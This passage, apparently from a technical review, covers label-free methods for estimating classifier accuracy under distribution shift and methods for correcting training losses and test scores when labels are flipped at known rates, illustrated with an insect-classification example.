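ATC's accuracy estimate is correct whenever as many correct predictions score below t as mistakes score above it, so the specimens below t need not be the misclassified ones. The choice of t guarantees this balance in the source. For example, if 60 of the 100 source mistakes score below t, then 40 correct predictions also score below t and offset the 40 mistakes above it. The balance is not guaranteed in the target. If a new lamp makes the classifier confidently wrong about pale mayflies, more mistakes score above t and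 the estimate is too optimistic.

Garg and colleagues analyze average thresholded confidence (ATC) in a simple model, where a linear classifier uses one feature that always indicates the correct class and one that is only correlated with it. They prove that the ATC estimate converges to the true accuracy if only that correlation changes. The estimate can be too high if the reliable feature loses the upper part of its range, because the inputs that disappear may include those whose correct predictions offset the confident mistakes.

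In the 2022 tests, ATC estimated accuracy much better than the earlier methods did. On reproductions of the ImageNet test set, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. It did much worse when known classes contained new subtypes, such as mayfly species missing from the training data of a classifier that recognises mayflies. On four datasets of this kind, the average error was 4 to 10 points for familiar subtypes and 7 to 18 points for new ones.

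### Accuracy-on-the-line

Another approach uses many models instead of one. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, start from a pattern that Miller and colleagues had reported, called accuracy-on-the-line. When researchers plot the source accuracy of many models against their target accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. The fit is best after a probit transformation Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For a model h with source accuracy A_S(h) and target accuracy A_T(h),

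$$\Phi^{-1}\big(A_T(h)\big) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(A_S(h)\big) + b$$

ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set, is a clear example. For 50 models, the line relating Φ⁻¹(accuracy) on the two test sets has slope a = 0.946 and intercept b = −0.309, with an R² of 0.997 (1 is a perfect fit). For a model with 76% accuracy on the original test set, Φ⁻¹(0.76) is 0.706, so the line gives 0.946 × 0.706 − 0.309 = 0.359, which corresponds to 64% accuracy on ImageNetV2.

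A laboratory can't fit this line for the second river without target labels. Source and target accuracies also don't always fall near a line. On Camelyon17, the tumour images from a new hospital, R² was 0.26, and models with the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies.

### Recovering the line from agreement

Two models agree on a photograph if they predict the same class, right or wrong, so measuring agreement needs no labels. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracy relation is weak, the agreement relation is also weak. They call this agreement-on-the-line and use it in a method called ALine-S:

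1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the source photographs and on the target photographs.
2. Transform these shares with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line through the pairs.
3. Check the fit. If it is poor, don't rely on the predictions.
4. Apply the line to each model's source accuracy to predict its target accuracy.

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. It predicts 66% for the example model, two percentage points above the value from the accuracy line.

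A second version, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the target. If G_S and G_T are the agreement rates of models h and h′, the two lines together give

$$\tfrac12\Big[\Phi^{-1}(A_T(h))+\Phi^{-1}(A_T(h'))\Big] = \Phi^{-1}(G_T) + a\Big(\tfrac12\Big[\Phi^{-1}(A_S(h))+\Phi^{-1}(A_S(h'))\Big]-\Phi^{-1}(G_S)\Big)$$

Every term on the right side of the equation can be measured without target labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, so three models give three equations, which is enough to solve for their three unknown target accuracies. With more models, ALine-D finds the best fit to all the equations.

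The table shows results from 2022. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are reproductions of CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the average error in predicted accuracy.

| Target data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | ALine-D error (points) | ATC error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
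| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

A developer could have spotted the problems with iWildCam and Camelyon17 from the agreement column, which is the main advantage over ATC. The column showed no sign of a problem with CIFAR-10.2, where the accuracy and agreement lines both fit almost perfectly but had different slopes (0.77 and 0.84).

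The laboratory can use checkpoints saved during a single training run instead of a large collection of independently trained networks. Baek and colleagues also tested this approach, and their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. However, they had no theory to explain why the two lines match, and other kinds of model, such as random forests, did not show the match in their tests.

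Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that all the models share. In the earlier example where the second river's database swaps the codes for mayflies and midges, all the agreement rates stay the same. The fit looks excellent, and the method predicts no loss of accuracy, even though the classifier is now wrong about every mayfly and midge it used to get right. Noisy labels can also break the linear relation.

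### Fine-tuned foundation models

Networks lightly fine-tuned from the same large pretrained model make many of the same mistakes. If they agree almost as often on the target data as on the source data, the agreement line lies too high and the predicted accuracy is too optimistic.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways to make the fine-tuned models differ: starting the final linear layer from different random weights, shuffling the order of the training data, and training on different subsets. Only random starting weights reliably made the two lines match. With linear classifiers on CLIP features and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D had an average relative error of 15% with random starting weights, 37% with shuffled data and 36% with subsets. Relative error is a percentage of the true accuracy, so 15% at a true accuracy of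 60% is nine percentage points.

Fine-tuned language models from different families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, fell on a common line. For question answering on new kinds of text, ALine-D's relative errors were between 1.6% and 6.3%. On images, ALine-D did better than ATC on OfficeHome, with errors of 13% to 18% compared with 28% to 84%, but worse on ImageNetV2, with 8% compared with 3%.

This comparison excludes target sets where agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less, including iWildCam and Camelyon17, so it measures the method's accuracy only on sets that passed the method's own check. The method also failed on different pretrained models used without fine-tuning. The paper advises developers not to rely on agreement as their only signal.

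### An upper bound from a trained critic

An estimate that is accurate on average can still be dangerously optimistic for one river. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look instead for an upper bound on the target error. Let R_S(h, c) and R_T(h, c) again be the shares of source and target inputs on which two classifiers disagree. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference:

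$$\Delta(h,c) = R_T(h,c) - R_S(h,c)$$

If f is the true labelling rule, disagreeing with f is the same as making a mistake. The target error is therefore exactly

$$R_T(h) = R_S(h) + \Delta(h,f)$$

The laboratory can't compute Δ(h, f) without target labels, but it can search for a rival classifier c, the critic, that makes the discrepancy as large as possible. The critic learns to agree with h on source photographs and to disagree with it on target photographs. If its discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule, then

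$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \Delta(h,c)$$

Replacing these quantities with measurements on n_S labelled source specimens and n_T unlabelled target specimens adds a margin. The specimens must be ones that neither the classifier nor the critic has trained on. A source specimen contributes between −1/n_S and 1/n_S to the measured sum, and a target specimen between 0 and 1/n_T. Hoeffding's inequality for variables with different ranges then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

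$$R_T(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,c) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

Suppose the classifier misclassifies 10% of source specimens, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source specimens and 35% of target specimens. With 10,000 specimens from each river and δ = 1%, the margin is 3.4 points. The bound on the target error is 10 + (35 − 3) + 3.4 = 45.4%, so target accuracy is at least 54.6%.

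Training the critic requires a loss that rewards disagreement. If h predicts class y for a target photograph, and the critic's logits for the K classes are c_1(x), …, c_K(x), Rosenfeld and Garg use

$$\ell_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left(1+\exp\Big(c_y(x)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne y}c_j(x)\Big)\right)$$

Whenever the critic also predicts y, c_y is at least the average of the other logits, so the loss is at least 1. A low average loss therefore guarantees frequent disagreement. The losses in earlier work did not provide this guarantee.

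### Why the bound is only "almost" provable

The proof assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. Relying on the bound therefore still requires trusting a claim about the target, but one that is easier to judge than a direct claim about the unknown error.

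The argument for this assumption is that the critic is trained specifically to disagree with the deployed classifier, whereas the true labels were not chosen to make that classifier fail. Even a simple critic should therefore disagree with the classifier at least as much as the true labels do. This bound is usually much tighter than the classical divergence bound because it considers only rivals of the deployed classifier, while the classical bound guards against the worst pair of hypotheses.

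The critic is a linear function of the network's features or logits, so it can only use differences that appear in them. With the swapped codes, every critic has a discrepancy of zero, so the bound stays near the source error however wrong the classifier is.

Domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart, also weakens the assumption. A critic with discrepancy Δ can serve as a domain discriminator by guessing "target" whenever it disagrees with h. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, its accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, or 66% for the critic in the example. Training that makes such discriminators inaccurate therefore keeps the critic's discrepancy small, even if the true error is large.

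Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with δ = 1%. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and the true error, and how often the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Type of output | Other training: gap (points) | Held (%) | Domain-adversarial training: gap (points) | Held (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average confidence | Estimate | 10.6 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
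| ATC | Estimate | 6.7 | 30.0 | 8.4 | 18.3 |
| Critic on features | Bound | 28.1 | 100.0 | 19.2 | 100.0 |
| Critic on logits | Bound | 15.0 | 98.9 | 9.4 | 75.0 |
| Critic on logits, no margin | Estimate | 8.3 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 41.7 |

Even without domain-adversarial training, ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points. The critic on logits overestimated it in about 1% of cases, and then by only 0.1 points. With domain-adversarial training, the critic on logits overestimated accuracy in a quarter of cases, by an average of 5.3 points, so a developer who uses such training should prefer the looser bound from the full features.

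These success rates describe the benchmarks from 2023. The δ in the theorem covers only the random choice of specimens, so it does not imply that the assumption will hold for 99% of future rivers. With 102 labelled target specimens, the one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives an upper bound with a 15-point margin at 99% confidence. That margin is about equal to the critic's average gap on logits, and the bound requires no assumption about the shift.

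### Estimators from 2025

Later tests were harder on ATC. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, argue that a single confidence threshold ignores differences between classes, since a prediction of "midge" may be reliable at a confidence where "mayfly" is not. Their estimator places reference points, or anchors, among the logit vectors of held-out source examples. Each anchor has a position a_j, a positive or negative strength p_j, and a parameter v_j that sets how quickly its influence fades. For a logit vector z, with σ the logistic function and d the cosine distance, the estimated probability of a correct prediction is

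$$P(\text{correct}\mid z) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j p_j\,e^{-v_j^2\,d(z,a_j)^2}\Big)$$

ALSA fits its anchors to the correct and incorrect source predictions, then averages the resulting probabilities of correctness over the target data. For inputs too far from the anchors, it uses the chance level 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The estimate is correct if similar logits imply the same probability of correctness in the source and target data, but the paper gives no bound on the error when they don't. Logits should preserve information that the softmax discards, but the cosine distance discards some of it. For example, it treats (6, 1, 1) and (12, 2, 2) as identical because they point in the same direction.

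The table gives average errors in percentage points. COT (confidence optimal transport) measures how far the softmax outputs are from a reference distribution of class labels. CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C contain artificially corrupted images, MNIST-M contains altered digits, and Office-31 shows office objects in three domains.

| Target data | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |
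| CIFAR-10C | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100C | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
| Amazon reviews, new subpopulation | 5.90 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| MNIST-M | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| Office-31 | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |

ALSA avoided the very large errors but was less accurate than an older method on the first three datasets. A laboratory without target labels would not know which dataset the data from its second river resembles.

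Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compare 12 label-free scores. They find that confidence works better in combination with dispersity, the spread of predictions over the classes. If a new lamp makes the classifier call nearly everything a midge with 99% confidence, average confidence misses the problem, but dispersity reveals it. Their best score overall, the nuclear norm, combines both. It is the sum of the singular values of the matrix P whose n rows are the softmax outputs for the target inputs, scaled by its maximum:

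$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,K)\cdot n}}$$

With 100 classes and a large sample, the score is 1 if all predictions are certain and spread evenly over the classes. It falls to 0.1 if the classifier is certain that everything belongs to one class, and to 0.01 if every prediction gives all classes equal probability.

Across four groups of image tests, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.98 with true accuracy, compared with 0.89 for ATC. To convert a score such as 0.6 into an estimated accuracy, a developer has to fit the relation between score and accuracy on labelled test sets, for example artificially corrupted source photographs, and assume that the real shift follows the same relation. The paper's real test sets, such as sketches and new photographs of ImageNet classes, mostly lay near the line fitted to corrupted images.

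The score also wrongly indicates that a classifier is failing when the catch itself is uneven. It became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one, and insect samples are usually far more uneven than that. Average confidence was one of the weaker scores in the balanced tests, but it remained consistently correlated with accuracy under such imbalance.

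One of the 12 scores, SoftmaxCorr, addresses this problem with a separate large vision-language model. Given only the class names, this model predicts the classes of the target images, and its average predictions serve as the expected class frequencies. SoftmaxCorr then measures how well the classifier's outputs match these frequencies. In a test that ranked models by accuracy, its rank correlation was 0.96 on ImageNet-A, compared with 0.84 for the nuclear norm. On iWildCam's camera-trap images it was only 0.62, compared with 0.88 for the nuclear norm and 0.91 for average confidence. The vision-language model has no target labels either, so if it confuses the insect species in the second river, its expected frequencies will be wrong too.

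## Learning and testing with labels flipped at known rates

Every method so far treats the source labels as correct, but technicians sometimes misidentify specimens. As a result, the classifier learns from wrong labels in training, and its test score is distorted. A laboratory can correct for both effects if it knows how often its technicians mistake each class for each of the others.

The noise matrix T contains these probabilities. Its entry T_ij is the probability that a specimen of true class i has the recorded label j. Suppose technicians record 20% of mayflies as midges and 10% of midges as mayflies:

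$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

This is class-conditional noise, in which the chance of a flip depends only on the true class. It excludes flips that depend on the photograph, as when blurred images are mislabeled more often. Under symmetric noise, every class has the same flip rate η, and flipped labels are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes.

### Which flips change the best classifier

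Let p_k(x) be the probability that photograph x shows class k. Under symmetric noise, the probability that its recorded label is k is

$$\tilde p_k(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_k(x) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\big(1-p_k(x)\big) = \Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)p_k(x) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}$$

If η is below 1 − 1/K, the factor in front of p_k(x) is positive, so the most probable true class is also the most probable recorded label. The best possible classifier is therefore the same for noisy labels as for clean ones. When η equals 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten, the recorded labels carry no information about the true ones.

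Unequal flip rates change the best classifier. With the matrix above, a photograph that shows a mayfly with probability p is recorded as "mayfly" with probability 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.7p + 0.1. This exceeds 50% only if p exceeds 57%, so a classifier fitted to the recorded labels predicts "midge" even when the chance of a mayfly is 55%. The laboratory can lower the threshold on the noisy probability to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 45%, or convert each noisy probability p̃ back to p = (p̃ − 0.1)/0.7. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) also corrects the probabilities after training instead of changing the loss.

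These results describe the best of all possible classifiers. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that even mild symmetric noise can reduce a linear model to little better than random guessing. Flexible networks also lose accuracy, because they learn from a limited number of labels and can memorize the wrong ones. In the paper's tests, 20% symmetric flips lowered a 32-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 86.6%.

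### A corrected loss for two classes

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the training loss with one whose average over the random flips equals the original loss. For a given prediction, let ℓ₊ be the loss if the specimen is a mayfly and ℓ₋ the loss if it is a midge. The corrected losses ℓ̃₊ and ℓ̃₋ apply to the recorded labels. They have to give the right average for true mayflies and for true midges:

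$$\begin{aligned}
0.8\,\tilde\ell_+ + 0.2\,\tilde\ell_- &= \ell_+\\
0.1\,\tilde\ell_+ + 0.9\,\tilde\ell_- &= \ell_-
\end{aligned}
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
\tilde\ell_+=\frac{0.9\,\ell_+-0.2\,\ell_-}{0.7},\qquad
\tilde\ell_-=\frac{0.8\,\ell_--0.1\,\ell_+}{0.7}$$

The denominator is 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, where ρ₊ is the share of mayflies recorded as midges and ρ₋ is the share of midges recorded as mayflies.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the classifier predicts "mayfly". The corrected loss is −2/7 if the recorded label is "mayfly" and 8/7 if it is "midge". For true mayflies, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−2/7) + 0.2 × 8/7 = 0, and for true midges 0.1 × (−2/7) + 0.9 × 8/7 = 1, the same as the original loss with clean labels.

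Minimizing the average corrected loss on n noisy examples gives a classifier ĥ with a guarantee about clean data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_\ell(\hat h)\le \min_{h\in H}R_\ell(h)+4L_\rho\,\mathfrak{R}(H)+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad L_\rho=\frac{1+|\rho_+-\rho_-|}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}\,L$$

R_ℓ is the average original loss on correctly labelled data, and L limits how fast that loss changes with the classifier's output. The Rademacher complexity 𝔑(H), written with a Gothic R in the formula, measures how well the hypothesis space can fit random labels. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the work, gives the exact constant L_ρ.

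For linear classifiers, the complexity shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so multiplying L by a factor multiplies the data needed by the square of that factor. Flip rates of 20% and 10% give a factor of 1.1/0.7 ≈ 1.57, so the laboratory needs about 2.5 times as many labels as it would without noise. If both rates are 40%, it needs 25 times as many, and if both are 45%, 100 times as many. Neither paper includes this factor in the last term of the bound, but that term should grow too, because correcting a loss between 0 and 1 widens its range by the same factor.

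Some of this penalty comes from the method of proof. For a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) gives a bound in which the flips affect only a separate, linear part and the complexity term does not depend on the noise.

### Backward and forward correction

Patrini and colleagues extend this approach to any number of classes. Backward correction collects the losses for all K possible labels in a vector ℓ and multiplies it by the inverse of T:

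$$\ell^{\leftarrow}=T^{-1}\ell$$

For two classes this gives the formulas above. It works only if T is invertible, and it amplifies random variation if T is nearly singular.

Forward correction changes the predictions instead. If the network gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a mayfly, the recorded label should be "mayfly" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. Training compares this 73% with the recorded label, but in deployment the laboratory uses the original 90%. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier that minimizes this loss also minimizes the loss on clean labels. The guarantee is weaker than for backward correction because it covers only that classifier, not the loss of every classifier, but forward correction doesn't need to invert T.

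Patrini and colleagues tested both methods by artificially flipping labels between similar classes, such as cat and dog. The table gives accuracy on clean test data.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, 20% flips (%) | CIFAR-10, 60% flips (%) | CIFAR-100, 20% flips (%) | CIFAR-100, 60% flips (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy, uncorrected | 85.0 | 57.6 | 63.5 | 17.1 |
| Backward, true T | 83.8 | 75.2 | 53.8 | 36.8 |
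| Backward, estimated T | 83.8 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 18.5 |
| Forward, true T | 86.3 | 84.5 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| Forward, estimated T | 87.0 | 74.8 | 64.2 | 15.9 |

With the true matrix of flip rates, forward correction came close to the accuracy reached without added noise (87.8% on CIFAR-10 and 68.5% on CIFAR-100). At a 20% flip rate, backward correction did worse than no correction, even though its loss is unbiased. Patrini and colleagues suspect numerical problems in the matrix inversion or in the optimization. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences mean little.

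### Losses that tolerate symmetric flips

Some losses need no correction under symmetric noise. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) calls a loss noise-tolerant if minimizing it on noisy labels produces a classifier as accurate as minimizing it on clean ones. A sufficient condition, which *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) studied for two classes, is that the losses for all possible labels of an input add up to a constant C. For a specimen of true class y, the average loss under symmetric noise is then

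$$(1-\eta)\,\ell_y+\frac{\eta}{K-1}(C-\ell_y)=\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)\ell_y+\text{constant}$$

Below the critical rate, the same classifier minimizes the average loss on both noisy and clean labels, for any hypothesis space. The mean absolute error between the softmax output and the recorded label meets the condition because it equals 2(1 − p_y), which sums to the constant 2(K − 1) over all K labels. Cross-entropy, −ln p_y, does not meet the condition and has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels can dominate training.

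Mean absolute error tolerates wrong labels but makes the network harder to train. Suppose the network gives the recorded class a probability of 1%. With cross-entropy, the gradient that raises this class's logit is 1 − p_y = 0.99, but with mean absolute error it is 2p_y(1 − p_y) ≈ 0.02. The network therefore learns little from a wrong label, but equally little from a correct label to which it gives a low probability. At the start of training with 100 classes, it gives the correct label a probability of about 1% for nearly every specimen.

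Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, limit the length of the logit vector during training instead. This bounds any of the usual losses. Their results on CIFAR-10 include class-conditional flips and a set of labels with real human mistakes:

| Loss | Symmetric, 20% (%) | Symmetric, 50% (%) | Class-conditional, 40% (%) | Human mistakes (%) |
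|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 86.7 | 70.9 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Mean absolute error | 88.9 | 75.7 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| Cross-entropy, clipped | 91.6 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 82.1 |
| Mean absolute error, clipped | 90.8 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 82.8 |

Mean absolute error beat cross-entropy only under symmetric noise, the case its theory covers. Clipping still added 10 points to it at 50% flips, so optimization was limiting its performance even there. The theory for clipping is weaker than these results. For clipped cross-entropy under symmetric noise, Wei and colleagues bound the extra loss by ηK/((1 − η)K − 1) times the gap between the largest and smallest possible loss. With ten classes and 50% flips, the multiplier is 1.25. The extra loss can never exceed the gap itself, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case.

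### Estimating the noise matrix

A photograph that certainly shows a mayfly is called an anchor point. Its recorded label is "mayfly" with probability 80% and "midge" with probability 20%, and these probabilities are the mayfly row of T. Patrini and colleagues train a network on the noisy labels, find the photograph with the highest predicted probability for each class, and use the network's output for that photograph as the class's row of T. This requires no clean labels, but each chosen photograph has to be an anchor point and the network's probabilities have to be accurate. The method estimated T poorly on CIFAR-100, possibly because each class has few images.

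Without anchor points, the noisy data may not determine T. If no photograph shows a mayfly with more than 90% certainty, the highest noisy probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 73%, and the estimated flip rate is 27% instead of 20%. True probabilities of up to 90% with 20% flips produce the same recorded labels as true probabilities of up to 100% with 27% flips. Mutual irreducibility, a condition Natarajan and colleagues cite from Scott and others, excludes such cases by requiring that neither class's distribution be a mixture that contains the other's. Estimators of π for unseen classes rely on the same kind of assumption. The flip rates must also add up to less than 100%, because otherwise "mayfly" and "midge" could be swapped without changing the data.

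A small trusted set avoids these assumptions. If an expert re-identifies 400 true mayflies and finds 80 recorded as midges, the flip rate is 20%, give or take four points. But a matrix for 85 classes has 7,140 flip rates, and most would be estimated from very few specimens. Clean labels may also be more useful for training than for estimating flip rates. On Clothing1M, a set of a million noisily labelled photographs of clothes, Patrini and colleagues estimated T from 50,000 images with both clean and noisy labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2%, and fine-tuning the corrected network on them gave 80.4%.

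Several annotators can replace the expert if their mistakes are independent. If two technicians each mislabel a share e of both classes, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the specimens, so a disagreement rate of 18% implies that e is 10%. If flip rates differ between classes and technicians, three technicians are enough for two classes. Their eight possible label patterns give seven independent frequencies, which match the seven unknowns (six flip rates and the share of mayflies). But if all three confuse the same look-alike species, they agree on the wrong label and the estimated flip rates are too low. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that majority votes reduce random errors but not shared biases.

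An error in T biases the guarantee, and more data cannot remove the bias. With an estimate T̂, the corrected loss averages to T T̂⁻¹ℓ instead of ℓ. If the laboratory assumes that technicians record 25% of mayflies as midges when the true rate is 20%, it sets the noisy threshold at 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 42.5%. This threshold corresponds to a true probability of 46% instead of 50%, however many specimens the laboratory collects.

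### Correcting a noisy test score

Similar algebra applies to a test set. With two classes, true error e and symmetric flips at rate η, the classifier disagrees with the recorded label if exactly one of them is wrong:

$$m=e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)e\quad\Rightarrow\quad e=\frac{m-\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

If a classifier's true error is 5% and 10% of the labels are flipped, its measured error is 14%. If the laboratory assumes a flip rate of 12%, it calculates a true error of 0.02/0.76 ≈ 2.6%, about half the correct value. If it assumes 15%, the result is negative. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) analyses how noisy accuracy relates to clean accuracy under class-conditional noise. When flip rates differ between classes, the laboratory can tabulate predictions against recorded labels and invert the flip-rate matrix T to recover the table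 for the true labels.

If experts checked 400 random test specimens, they could measure a 10% flip rate to within about three percentage points. The corrected error could then be anywhere from 1.4% to 8.1%, even with an unlimited test set. Testing the classifier directly on those 400 checked specimens would give an error of 5%, plus or minus about 2.2 points, without any assumption about the noise.

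The correction also requires that flips be independent of the classifier's mistakes. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the deviation from the formula in terms of the covariance between the noise rate and the classifier's correctness. In the example, if the classifier errs only on specimens that the technician also mislabelled, its errors match the wrong labels, so the measured error is 5% instead of 14%. If it errs only on correctly labelled specimens, the measured error is 15%.

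In real data, label errors and model mistakes can be strongly dependent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the two were independent, no model could score much above 89.5%, but one has scored 98.8%, so it must reproduce most of the wrong labels. Models may partly recall these labels from training, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

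### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors often let a model choose which ones to check. *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) supplies a justification, a proof that a recorded label is probably wrong if a classifier trained on the noisy data has low confidence in it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method called confident learning on ten test sets:

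1. Predict class probabilities for each example with a model that did not train on it.
2. Estimate how often each pair of recorded and true labels occurs, assuming class-conditional noise. An example recorded as a midge counts as a likely mayfly if its mayfly probability is at least the average for examples recorded as mayflies.
3. Add up the estimated wrong pairs to get the number of errors, and flag that many examples, starting with those where the recorded class falls furthest behind the best alternative.

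Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample. They confirmed 51% of the flagged errors on average, which implies an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of drawings.

These rates are lower bounds because the method misses many errors. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet, they found problems in 41% of the flagged images but also in 16% of the unflagged ones, and there were eight times as many unflagged images. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that ImageNet's true error rate is closer to 20%. In more than half of the unflagged images with problems, two labels both applied. Without such cases, the experts' figures imply a rate of about 9%.

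Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with seven trained annotators, who worked through groups of related classes and saw suggestions from models. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. Even careful relabelling is not final, since Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared these labels with an earlier relabelling and found that the two agreed for only 86% of images on whether the original label was right.

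Correcting the labels usually has little effect on the overall ranking of models. Northcutt and colleagues found the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but on the corrected images alone it nearly reversed. NASNet, best on the original labels, fell to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned the annotators' systematic mistakes. If the share of corrected images rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50. How the images were selected may explain part of the reversal, because a ResNet-50 flagged them and proposed the corrections.

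Comparisons between different kinds of model are more sensitive to the choice of labels. With Volkov and colleagues' new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet but by 5–6% for multimodal language models, which could not learn ImageNet's labelling patterns in the same way.

Benchmarks that keep only the images models get wrong tend to collect label errors. Guo found that 61% of the images that all 66 supervised classifiers missed have wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of all images. This group contains about a fifth of the wrong labels, so at least one classifier predicted the wrong label for each of the other four-fifths. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from such failures, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring these images moved the ten best models by at most two places. In ImageNet-A, where people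 selected clear images after the filtering, about 10% of the labels were wrong, which is no higher than in ImageNet itself.

Language-model benchmarks also contain wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a statistical model to right and wrong answers and flags items that don't fit. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. One reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, matched the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for comparable models. This could mean that the benchmark was in its training data or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

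## Label errors that depend on the input

Labelling errors concentrate on difficult specimens, but the corrections for known flip rates assume that technicians mislabel a blurred mayfly no more often than a sharp one. A technician who always recognises an intact mayfly may have to guess when its tail has broken off, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray. Automatic annotators also err more often when the input contains little evidence of its class. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) cite a 2021 test by Chen and colleagues whose results contradict the assumption that error rates in real datasets depend only on the true class.

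When label errors depend on the input, the noise matrix T becomes T(x), and the flip rates differ between photographs. In *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022) call estimating T(x) from noisy data alone ill-posed, because more than one matrix can fit the same data.

### Two explanations for the same labels

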